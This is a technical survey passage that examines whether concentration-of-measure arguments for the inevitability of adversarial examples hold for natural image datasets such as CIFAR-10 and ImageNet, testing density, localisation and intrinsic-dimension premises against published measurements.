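# Whether concentration-of-measure arguments apply to natural image distributions

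## Adversarial examples and the argument that they are inevitable

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, and the ones discussed here are mostly neural networks that sort images. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example of a stop sign altered so that a driving system reads it as a speed-limit sign. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) traces the current wave of research to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who showed pairs of images that people could not tell apart but neural networks labelled differently. Researchers have since built hundreds of networks designed to resist such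 changes, and all of them still have adversarial examples.

From 2018 on, several groups of theorists offered a reason why adversarial examples might be inevitable. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to every set that is not very small. If the set of images a classifier gets wrong is not very small, then almost every image is close to a mistake, and no change of network or training method can help unless it also removes the mistakes. The theorems are sound, but they rest on assumptions about how data are distributed, and it is far from obvious that natural images satisfy them.

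### Images, norms and perturbation budgets

An image with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each value. If the values run from 0 to 1, every possible image lies in the pixel cube, [0, 1]ⁿ. Most points in this cube look like television static.

Most of the experiments use three datasets. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) contains small grey-level images of handwritten digits. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) contains tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. ImageNet is much larger, with more than 1.2 million training photographs listed on its download page (ImageNet, 2017). The photographs come from Flickr and other search engines and are labelled by hand with 1,000 object categories (ImageNet, 2012). They vary in size, so researchers usually crop them to 224 × 224 pixels.

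| Dataset | Image size | Pixel values | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 after cropping, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 100,000, plus 50,000 for validation |

To say how large a change is, researchers use a norm, a rule for measuring the length of the difference δ between the altered image and the original. Two norms matter here:

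- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, max |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²).

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an image. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker can change every value at once by up to ε. An ℓ2 limit applies to the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can make a few large changes or thousands of tiny ones.

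*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with the perturbation limits that are now customary: 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for ImageNet. Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight steps of brightness. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who shifts all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit but changes the image by √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, in the ℓ2 norm, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Croce and colleagues took these limits from earlier work, which had chosen them so that an image's true label should stay the same within them.

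The leaderboard ranks networks by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every possible change within the budget. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so RobustBench estimates it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, each tried on the images that survived the earlier ones. The attacks can miss adversarial examples, so the published number is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The robust accuracies quoted from here on are also measured figures, meaning the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attacks tried.

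*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 75.28% against changes of up to eight brightness steps (8/255). It therefore fails on roughly one image in four under attack. The best ordinary network labels 99.5% of unaltered images correctly. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 76.63% for a network with random components, but under a variant of AutoAttack for randomised models. The original leaderboard rules excluded such models because standard attacks are less effective against them. If the inevitability argument applied to CIFAR-10, it would explain why defences have stalled short of ordinary accuracy.

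### Three definitions of an adversarial example

"Gives it a wrong label" leaves unspecified what the label is compared with. Diochnos and colleagues identified three definitions in the literature. In what follows, f is the classifier, c is the ground-truth labelling (the function taken to give the correct label of every input, including perturbed ones), x is the original image, and x′ is an altered image within ε of x.

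- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier's answer differs from its answer on the original.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier is wrong about the altered image itself.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier's answer on the altered image differs from the true label of the original.

The prediction-change, corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree under two conditions. If the classifier labels the original correctly, then f(x) = c(x), and prediction change coincides with corrupted instance. If the alteration does not change the true label, then c(x′) = c(x), and corrupted instance coincides with error region. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, note that both conditions nearly hold for accurate image classifiers and small perturbations, so experimenters can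 usually ignore the distinction.

The difference between the prediction-change and error-region definitions of an adversarial example matters for theory. Diochnos and colleagues worked out a case in which inputs are strings of random bits and the correct label is "yes" when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule looks at two bits and the classifier has learned a rule that looks at twenty. On a typical input about ten of those twenty bits are 0, so changing the classifier's answer from "no" to "yes" takes about ten flips. Making the classifier wrong never takes more than three. Setting the two bits of the true rule to 1 makes the correct answer "yes", while the classifier almost always still answers "no". In the rare case where it also answers "yes", flipping one of the other bits it looks at makes it wrong. The classifier is therefore fairly robust under the prediction-change definition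 but fragile under the error-region definition.

The definitions also differ for a perfect classifier, one that matches the ground truth on every input. Under the error-region definition, it has no adversarial examples because it has no error region. Under the other two, it can have many, wherever a small change to an input crosses a true boundary between classes. This difference separates the two forms of the inevitability argument.

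### Concentration of measure

The ε-expansion of a set of images A, written A_ε, is the set of all points within distance ε of A. If E is the error set, the inputs on which f and c disagree, then E_ε contains exactly the images that an attacker with budget ε can turn into a mistake. For a probability distribution μ over images, the probability μ(E_ε) is therefore the adversarial risk under the error-region definition.

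How much the expansion gains depends on where the set lies, so theorists ask about the least favourable case for the attacker. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, define the concentration function as

h(α, ε) = the smallest value of μ(A_ε) over all sets A with μ(A) ≥ α.

A classifier with an error rate of at least α is most robust when its errors fall on the set that attains this minimum. Its robustness is then 1 − h(α, ε), the intrinsic robustness of the distribution. This is an upper bound, and the definition doesn't guarantee that any training procedure can find a classifier that reaches it.

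A distribution has concentration of measure when h(α, ε) is close to 1 even for small α and ε. Many distributions lack this property. For example, if half the probability lies in one tight cluster and half in another ten units away, expanding the first cluster by one unit leaves its probability at one half.

The standard example of a distribution that does have it is the spherical Gaussian, the bell curve in n dimensions, where every coordinate varies independently with the same standard deviation σ. A classical result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, identifies the sets that grow most slowly under ℓ2 expansion. They are half-spaces, meaning everything on one side of a flat cut. That makes the concentration function easy to compute. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. A half-space with probability α consists of the points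 whose first coordinate is below σΦ⁻¹(α). Expanding it by ε moves the cut to σΦ⁻¹(α) + ε. Hence

h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ).

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions. If points in that space follow a Gaussian distribution with σ = 1 and the error set has probability 1%, at least about 99.6% of points lie within distance 5 of an error, however the errors are arranged. This is because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33 and Φ(−2.33 + 5) is about 99.6%. A typical point has length √3072, about 55, so a perturbation of 5 is only about a tenth of its length. Even if the error rate were one in a million, at least about 60% of points would lie within 5 of an error.

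The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions n, so a step of 5 has the same effect in ten dimensions as in ten thousand. Dimension matters because the typical length of a point grows as σ√n, which makes the same step smaller relative to the data as n increases. In this sense, high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable for a Gaussian.

The result also depends on the Gaussian having the same spread in every direction. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extends the inequality to Gaussians that vary more in some directions than in others. For the ℓ2 norm, the largest standard deviation in any direction replaces σ, and the slowest-growing set is a half-space cut across that direction. Suppose 3,071 of the 3,072 directions keep a standard deviation of 1 and the other has 5. The typical length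 of a point barely changes, but under the same budget of 5, a 1% error set at the far end of the long direction grows only to Φ(−2.33 + 1), or about 9%. Stretching one direction has reduced the risk from near certainty to 9%, at least for a classifier whose errors lie at that end. We therefore can't tell from the number of pixels whether images are concentrated.

### From two spheres to a general theorem

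The link between this geometry and test error goes back to an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018). Gilmer, Metz and colleagues drew points uniformly from two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, and trained a network with two hidden layers to classify which sphere each point came from. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

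They then searched for errors deliberately, moving a point step by step in the direction that most increased the network's loss and returning it to its sphere after each step so that its true label stayed the same. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. Errors were therefore much closer to a typical point than other data points were, even though they were too rare to turn up in 20 million trials.

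Gilmer and colleagues proved that on a high-dimensional sphere, even a small error rate puts most points close to an error. For a given error rate, the average distance to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off. In high dimension nearly all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface must reach almost to the equator, and most points are close to it. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n, where μ(E) is the error rate and n is the dimension. In 500 dimensions this limit is roughly 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and only about 0.41 for an error rate of 10⁻²⁰. Networks of three quite different designs, at many stages of training, all came close to the limit.

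On the spheres, a network can become much more robust only by making fewer errors. A simpler network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, found a perfect solution with unlimited training data and no longer had adversarial examples. When trained on a million points, the same network still had them, despite an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰.

The paper also gives an early reason for caution about applying the conclusion to images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1% of the images and lay at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the rest. They cut across one of the directions in which the digits vary most, the same method that weakens the bound for a stretched Gaussian. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3, about a fifth as far. The network's error rate alone therefore does not force its errors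 to be so close to the other images.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the argument applies to any distribution with concentration of measure, not just to spheres, and under any measure of distance. Their proof uses an older version of the concentration function, which considers only sets of probability at least one half. Let r(b) be the largest probability that can remain outside the b-expansion of such a set. The claim is that if a classifier's error rate is greater than r(b), the b-expansion of its error set E covers more than half of all inputs.

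Let E be the set of errors, and let r(b) be the largest probability that can lie farther than b from a set of probability at least one half. If E has probability greater than r(b), then more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Suppose they did not. Then the set S of inputs farther than b from every error would have probability at least one half, so at most r(b) of the probability would lie farther than b from S. Since E has more probability than that, some error would lie within b of a point in S, which contradicts the definition of S. Once an attacker can reach an error from more than half of all inputs, a further budget b₂ extends the reach to at least 1 − r(b₂) of them. For a spherical Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each direction, if errors have probability 1%, a budget just over 2.33σ reaches an error from more than half of all inputs, and a further 2.33σ raises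 that share to at least 99%.

In terms of h the theorem is shorter still. Mahloujifar and colleagues restated it in 2019 as

adversarial risk ≥ h(error rate, ε),

which follows at once, since h is by definition the least that the expansion of a set of that size can cover.

The 2018 paper applies the theorem to many spaces, including a large class called normal Lévy families. In these, r(b) is at most a constant times e^(−kb²n), with distances scaled so that typical points have length about 1. The size of the perturbation an attacker needs therefore shrinks like 1/√n. Spheres and suitably scaled Gaussians belong to this class. So does any distribution with independent coordinates, if distance means the number of coordinates changed. Diochnos and colleagues had already calculated how many changes are needed for strings of random bits. With 10,000 bits, about 117 flips raise an error rate of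 1% to a risk of 50%, and about 234 raise it to 99%.

Mahloujifar and colleagues remarked that natural spaces seem more likely to be Lévy families than not, but left the question of whether images form one to future work. Their examples don't settle the question, because they are uniform distributions over symmetrical shapes or distributions with independent coordinates, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly dependent.

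### The two forms of the argument

The 2018 theorem, applied to images, gives an argument with three premises. This argument can be called the error-set form because it starts from the classifier's mistakes.

1. The classifier errs on a set of inputs with probability at least α, for some α above zero.
2. The distribution of images has concentration of measure, so that h(α, ε) is close to 1.
3. The budget ε is too small to change the true label of an image.

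Almost every image therefore lies within ε of one that the classifier gets wrong. The theorem doesn't use the third premise, but without it, the misclassified neighbour of a cat picture might really show a dog, and few people would count that mistake as an adversarial example of the cat. If the premise holds, every correctly classified image within ε of an error has an adversarial example by all three definitions.

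A larger ε makes the second premise easier to satisfy and the third harder. A better classifier has a smaller α, so the argument requires stronger concentration at the same ε. If the classifier makes no errors, nothing follows from the argument, because h(0, ε) is zero.

A second argument, which may be called the class-volume form, concerns changes in the classifier's prediction and does not rely on the classifier making mistakes. It starts from the volume of the pixel cube that the classifier assigns to a class. Ali Shafahi and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem.

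4. Each class has bounded density: no part of the pixel cube holds more than a fixed multiple of the probability that a uniform spread over all possible images would put there. The multiple for class c is the density bound, U_c.
5. The classifier labels every point of the pixel cube, static included, and gives the class in question at most half of the volume.
6. The budget ε is small to a human viewer.

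This form of the argument uses concentration of measure on the cube, which mathematicians have proved. If a classifier assigns a class to at most half of the cube's volume, points with other labels fill at least half, and the points within ε of them fill nearly all of it. Only images in the small remaining region keep their label under every perturbation of size ε. If the density of the class is bounded, that region holds very little of the class's probability, so almost every image of the class is either already mislabelled or within ε of a point with a different label. This conclusion applies even to classifiers that make no mistakes on real images, which the error-set form of the argument does not cover.

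The fifth premise seems easy to satisfy, since at most one class can occupy more than half of the cube. The result depends more on the fourth. The density bound U_c always exists if the class has a density with a finite peak, but the sliver shrinks by only a limited amount at a given ε. A large enough U_c cancels that gain and makes the resulting bound vacuous, meaning true but uninformative.

Both forms establish that adversarial examples exist, but neither gives a way to find them, so an attacker with limited computing power might fail even where the theorem guarantees that one exists. For a defender, it matters more whether the premises hold for real images. If one fails, the argument no longer rules out a robust classifier, and the vulnerability of current networks needs another explanation.

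The following sections test these premises against what researchers have measured in real images, beginning with the density bound.

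## How thinly image classes are spread over the space of possible images

The class-volume form of the argument works only if no class packs its probability too densely into a small part of the pixel cube. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a theorem that makes this condition exact as a density bound, U_c. Density estimates from real photographs exceed the required bound by hundreds or thousands of orders of magnitude.

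### The theorem for the pixel cube

Let R be the region that a classifier labels c, and suppose R fills at most half of the cube. An image of class c is safe if every point within ε of it lies in R. The proof first bounds the volume of the safe region, then uses that bound to limit the probability that an image of class c is safe.

The volume step uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Draw a point from a spherical Gaussian with σ = 1 and replace each coordinate zᵢ by Φ(zᵢ). The new point is uniformly distributed over the cube. The curve Φ never rises more steeply than 1/√(2π), about 0.4, so two points that were √(2π)·ε apart end up at most ε apart. Expanding a set by ε in the cube therefore gains at least as much as expanding its Gaussian counterpart by √(2π)·ε. For any set A that fills at least half of the cube,

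vol(A_ε) ≥ Φ(√(2π)·ε).

Now let A be everything outside R. The safe region is what A_ε leaves uncovered, so its volume is at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε). A standard estimate for the tail of the bell curve, 1 − Φ(t) ≤ e^(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)), shows that this is at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε). By the definition of U_c, a region of volume v holds at most U_c·v of the probability of class c. A random image of class c is therefore misclassified, or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

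1 − U_c · e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

The published theorem has 2πε² in the exponent instead of πε². Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identified this as a misprint and took the correct version from the proof. The error comes from the appendix, which states the tail estimate with e^(−t²) instead of the bell curve's e^(−t²/2). The published formula is false in high dimensions. If a flat cut perpendicular to the cube's main diagonal divides it in half, the volume farther than ε from one of the halves shrinks roughly like e^(−6ε²), which is slower than e^(−2πε²).

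For a class spread evenly over the whole cube, U_c is 1, its smallest possible value, and the bound at ε = 1 is 99.3%. A change of length 1 is small, since two random points in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional cube lie about 23 apart. Shafahi and colleagues also proved a version for attackers who can change only a limited number of pixel values, but by any amount. For evenly spread images of CIFAR-10's size, changing 128 of the 3,072 values is enough for a guarantee of 99%.

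The theorem gives the same formula for the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each pixel value, as for the ℓ2 norm, but ℓ∞ budgets are much smaller. At the usual budget of 8/255, a set that fills half of the cube may grow to only about 53% of it. No better guarantee is possible. Suppose one class contains all images whose first pixel value is below one half, and the other class contains the rest. A classifier that checks this one value makes no mistakes, and about 94% of images keep their label under every ℓ∞ change of 8/255. So even for images that look like static, this kind of geometry does not make adversarial examples inevitable at the usual ℓ∞ budget.

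Shafahi and colleagues point out that the bound improves when a classifier assigns a class much less than half of the cube, as it must for at least one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But if a class's images are spread evenly over the cube, most of the improvement comes from ordinary errors. A classifier that assigns such a class a thousandth of the cube mislabels 99.9% of that class's images without any attack.

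### How large a density bound cancels the guarantee

At ε = 1, the bound falls to zero when U_c reaches about 145. This threshold rises with the budget, reaching about 10^138 at ε = 10, the value Shafahi and colleagues used to illustrate attacks on photographs.

Densities multiply across dimensions, so even a modest restriction on each pixel value can produce an enormous density. Suppose the images of a class used only the darker half of each pixel value's range. At CIFAR-10's size, they would fit into a smaller cube with volume 2^(−3072), or about 10^(−925). The density somewhere in that cube would be at least 10^925, and the theorem would give no guarantee for ε below about 26. The diameter of the whole pixel cube, the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one, is only √3072, or about 55.

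It helps to write the volume that a class occupies as e^(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values. The number e^(−λ) is then the average width of the class in each direction (a geometric mean), as a share of the full pixel range. In the example of the darker half, e^(−λ) is 0.5 and λ is about 0.69. Since U_c must be at least e^(λn), the bound stays vacuous until

ε ≈ √(λn/π), or equivalently a mean squared error of ε²/n ≈ λ/π.

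The mean squared error of a change is the average of the squared changes to the pixel values. It is at most 1, which occurs when every value moves from one end of its range to the other. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing when λ is greater than π, however large an error is allowed. λ exceeds π when the average width is below e^(−π), about 4.3% of the pixel range.

A companion theorem guarantees only that at least one image in the class has an adversarial example. Even this weaker guarantee requires the class to fill at least ½·e^(−πε²) of the cube, which leads to almost the same threshold.

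Shafahi and colleagues listed exponentially large values of U_c first among the ways around their theorem. They noted that neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated, which pushes U_c up. They also suggested that a low U_c indicates complex, varied images, and expected CIFAR-10 to have a lower value than MNIST. They did not estimate U_c for either dataset, and thought it impossible to know the exact properties of real image distributions.

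### Robust classifiers require localised classes

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, assumed that a robust classifier exists and worked out what the data must look like. Their inputs lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. They call a class (C, ε, δ)-concentrated if at least 1 − δ of its probability lies in some set S with a volume of at most C·e^(−nε). Later papers call such a class localised.

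Their Theorem 2.1 states that if a classifier has adversarial risk of at most δ under ℓ2 changes of size ε, then at least one class is localised with the same ε and δ. The constant C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. If the K classes are equally common, all of them are localised, with Kδ in place of δ.

The proof takes a class whose images are robust with probability at least 1 − δ. Let A be the region with that label, and let S be the part of A that lies at least ε inside its boundary. The robust images of the class all lie in S. Adding a ball of radius ε around every point of S gives a set that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a classical result about adding sets together, says that the n-th root of the volume of such a sum is at least the sum of the n-th roots. Hence

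vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ vol(S)^(1/n) + ε·vol(B)^(1/n),

where B is the unit ball. Since A lies inside B, replacing vol(B) by vol(A) keeps the inequality true. Rearranging it gives vol(S) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ·vol(A), which is at most e^(−nε)·vol(A).

The theorem shows less than it seems to, because one of its assumptions already makes the volume exponentially small. Pal and colleagues assume that all data stay at least ε away from the edge of the ball. Any such data fit into a smaller ball of radius 1 − ε, which has only (1 − ε)ⁿ of the volume. The robust classifier contributes only a further factor of vol(A)/vol(B), the share of the ball with the label in question. The theorem does need the assumption. Without it, a single class spread evenly over the whole ball would be a counterexample, because a classifier that gives every point the same label is perfectly robust on it.

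Reversing Shafahi and colleagues' proof gives a version for the pixel cube that doesn't need the assumption about the edge. If a classifier assigns a class at most half of the cube and is robust to ℓ2 perturbations of size ε on a fraction 1 − δ of the class's images, those images lie in a region of volume at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε). For CIFAR-10, at the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5, this bound is about 10% of the cube, so robustness at that budget requires only very mild localisation.

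In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) proved a similar result on the cube for changes to a few pixels, again without the assumption about the edge. If a classifier withstands changes to any ε of the n values, the robust images of some class fit into a volume of at most e^(−ε²/n)/(1 − v), where v is the share of the cube that the classifier gives to that class. They infer that ImageNet is localised because people can ignore a few altered pixels, but add that the parameters are unknown. The bound is weak for so few changes. For ten altered values in an ImageNet image, e^(−ε²/n) is 0.9993, so the class could still fill practically the whole cube.

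None of these theorems proves that localised classes allow a robust classifier. Two classes might occupy the same small region, so a robust classifier also requires the classes to lie far enough apart, a condition Pal and colleagues call strong concentration.

They give an example in which a robust classifier exists and the inevitability theorem fails. The data lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and distance is measured along the surface. Class 1 occupies a small cap around a point P, and its images are equally likely to be at any distance from P between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, and the classifier's boundary is the edge of the cap. An attacker who can move an image by at most 0.01 can push a class 1 image across the boundary only if it lies within 0.01 of the edge, as 10% of them do. In high dimensions, hardly any of class 2 lies close to the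 cap, because nearly all of the sphere's surface is near the equator, taking P as the pole. If the classes are equally common, the total risk is about 5%, however high the dimension.

Shafahi and colleagues also prove a theorem for the sphere, but it doesn't apply usefully to either class. It excludes Class 2, which covers more than half of the surface. Class 1 has infinite density at P, so the bound is vacuous. Cutting out a tiny area around P that holds 1% of the class would make the density finite, but still far too high for a useful bound. Nearly all of the class would remain in the cap, which in 100 dimensions covers less than 10^(−100) of the sphere.

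### "Concentrated" and "concentration of measure"

The 2023 paper's term "concentrated" is easily confused with concentration of measure, so Pal and colleagues changed it to "localized" in 2024. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made the same change. Localization describes how much of the cube a distribution takes up, whereas concentration of measure describes how quickly a set inside the distribution gains probability as it expands.

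A distribution can be localised and also have concentration of measure. The 2024 paper compares the two properties on a uniform distribution over a smaller cube with side a. As a shrinks, the distribution becomes more localised. Its concentration of measure stays the same if distance is the number of changed values, but becomes stronger if distance is ℓ2 length, because all ℓ2 distances inside the cube shrink with a.

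Localisation can defeat the class-volume form of the argument without weakening the error-set form. In the earlier example of images that use only the darker half of the range (a = 0.5, with 3,072 dimensions), the pixel-cube theorem guarantees nothing until ε is about 26. But if a classifier errs on 1% of these images, the error-set form gives an adversarial risk of at least 99% at ε = 0.93.

### Measuring the volume of real image classes

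Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated λ for the classes of three colour-image datasets. VegSeed contains photographs of the seeds of 15 vegetables, and Food-30 contains photographs of 30 kinds of food. ResynthDB contains pictures from ten AI image generators, and the task is to tell which generator made each one.

For each class they computed the principal components, a set of perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then took the smallest box aligned with these directions that contains every image of the class in the dataset. λ is minus the natural logarithm of the box's volume, divided by n. If the box contains the whole class, U_c is at least one divided by the box's volume. The table gives the average λ over the classes of each dataset. The last two columns, calculated from the formula λ/π, show the mean squared error below which the pixel-cube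 theorem guarantees nothing.

| Dataset | λ at 32 × 32 | λ at 48 × 48 | λ at 64 × 64 | λ at 96 × 96 | Threshold at 32 × 32 | Threshold at 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 0.41 | 0.86 |

For VegSeed at 32 × 32, the bound is vacuous until ε is about 28, half the diameter of the cube. At 96 × 96 it is vacuous until the mean squared error is about 0.93 out of a possible 1. Real attacks on these datasets typically need a mean squared error between 10^(−4) and 10^(−6).

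Much of the localisation comes from the datasets as a whole rather than the separate classes. A box around images from all 15 VegSeed classes still has a λ of 2.31 at 96 × 96, compared with an average of 2.91 for the single classes. Any theorem that requires images to be spread widely over the pixel cube would therefore be hard to apply even to a whole dataset.

There are good reasons to distrust the exact figures. A box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions, and a colour image of 96 × 96 pixels has 27,648 values. VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class and Food-30 only 500. The researchers therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe this as a numerical device, not an attempt to sample the true distribution. The 300 originals of a VegSeed class can span at most 299 directions,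 so the altered copies alone determine the box's width in the other 27,000 or so.

The rise of λ with resolution is also partly an artefact. With barely more samples than dimensions, the narrowest sides of the box come out much too short. For independent samples from any Gaussian, random-matrix theory implies that estimating λ from 30,000 samples inflates it by about 0.39 in 27,648 dimensions, but by only about 0.03 in 3,072. Copies of a few hundred photographs are far from independent, so the true inflation may be larger. A new photograph could also fall outside the box, in which case the box understates the volume of the class.

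Another error works in the opposite direction. A box extends to the most extreme image in every direction at once, and its corners contain nothing that resembles a real picture. For pure static at 32 × 32, the same method would give a λ of about −0.85, because the box would be tilted relative to the cube and extend beyond it. A value of 0.80 looks more localised when compared with −0.85 than with zero.

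The conclusion about the theorem still holds despite all this because the margin is so large. For an image of CIFAR-10's size, a class that covers half of the cube and the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the theorem guarantees nothing unless U_c is below about 10, which means a λ below 0.0008. The measured λ of 0.80 would have to be about a thousand times too large for the true value to meet that condition. The growth of λ with resolution is much less certain.

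### An independent estimate from image densities

A different method avoids both the box and most of the artificial copies. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a neural network to estimate the probability density at any given image. They used ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels and converted to greyscale, with horizontal flips as the only augmentation. They concluded from the average log density of 50,000 test images that natural images fill about 10^(−1.14n) of the cube, where n is 4,096. This makes λ about 2.6, so the pixel-cube theorem guarantees nothing for ε below about 58, in a cube with a diameter of 64.

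This figure covers ImageNet as a whole. On average, a single class can't be more widely spread than the whole dataset, so the problem is at least as bad for a typical class. To test the network, Guth and colleagues trained two copies on separate sets of 100,000 images. The copies assigned nearly the same density to each image, so the estimate doesn't depend much on which images were used for training. Both copies could still share a bias, and there is no proof that the method's densities are accurate.

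Other density models make a serious overestimate of λ unlikely. Guth and colleagues list results for eight models, including their own, on 64 × 64 ImageNet images, mostly in colour. The models need between 2.99 and 3.81 bits per pixel value to encode a test image, compared with 8 bits for raw storage, which corresponds to a λ between about 2.9 and 3.5. A model whose probabilities add up to one cannot, on average, give real images a higher log density than the true distribution does, so its score gives a lower limit on λ, apart from sampling error. Differences in how researchers prepare the images can shift the scores by half a bit (about 0.35 in λ) or more. At the upper end of the range, λ exceeds π and the theorem gives no guarantee at any budget.

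U_c is the highest density anywhere in a class, so a few very simple images might make it enormous even if the theorem still applies to textured ones. Guth and colleagues found that density differs between images by a factor of up to about 10^14,000, and is highest for small objects on blank backgrounds and lowest for dense textures. The proof can easily be adapted to cover only the part of a class whose density stays below a chosen limit. But a guarantee at ε = 5, ten times the customary ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, would require the natural logarithm of the density to be below about 0.02 per pixel value, compared with an ImageNet average of 2.6.

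Guth and colleagues present the wide range of densities as a lack of concentration of measure. They measured how much the log density varies from image to image, not how fast error sets expand, so their result does not settle whether the error-set form of the argument applies to photographs.

### Thickening the data with pixel noise

If images lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, they have no volume and U_c is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues address this by adding a random amount between −ε₁ and ε₁ to every pixel value, which spreads each image over a small cube and gives the class a positive volume. The theorem then applies to the noisy images, and an attacker can look for adversarial examples within a further distance ε₂ of them. In practice, researchers often move an image by a similar small random step before they begin an attack.

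The reply is logically sound, but the resulting guarantee is too weak to be useful. Adding noise of up to 8/255 in either direction to each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values spreads the image over a small cube with sides of 16/255, so the density can be as high as (255/16)^3072, or about 10^3,694. With that U_c, the theorem gives no guarantee until ε₂ is about 52, close to the pixel cube's diameter of 55. The noise alone has a typical ℓ2 length of about 1, which is already twice the customary perturbation budget of 0.5.

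A class with many different images could have a lower density, since its noisy images would be spread over more of the cube. But even a million images, far enough apart that their small cubes don't overlap, would lower U_c only from about 10^3,694 to 10^3,688. Adding more noise helps only if the noise is very large. If noise alone has to spread the class out, a guarantee at ε₂ = 5 requires noise of about ±0.49 on every pixel value, which would hide the picture because the pixel range is only 1 wide.

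## The low intrinsic dimension of image data

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, but its content can change in fewer independent ways. When a cat turns its head or the light dims, hundreds of pixel values change together. The intrinsic dimension of a set of images is the number of independent directions in which the images vary around any one of them. If a class has intrinsic dimension d, its images form a d-dimensional surface, or manifold, that is usually curved and lies inside the n-dimensional pixel cube. A small change can move an image along the surface in d directions and off it in the other n − d.

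Most estimates of d for the standard datasets fall between about 10 and 150. A low d weakens the error-set form of the inevitability argument, because images that vary in only a few directions can vary a lot in each. But it also leaves an attacker thousands of directions that lead away from the training data.

### How the estimators work

Most estimators of intrinsic dimension use the distances between neighbouring images. If points lie evenly on a d-dimensional surface, the number within a small distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r^d. Doubling r doubles the count on a curve, quadruples it on a sheet and multiplies it by about a million in 20 dimensions.

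Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel turned this into the nearest-neighbour likelihood estimator. Let T_j be the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour. Then

d ≈ 1 / (average of ln(T_k/T_j) over j = 1, …, k − 1).

If the density is constant nearby, the logarithms average 1/d, so inverting their average gives d. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applied this estimator to common image datasets, using k between 3 and 20 and averaging the logarithms over all the images before inverting.

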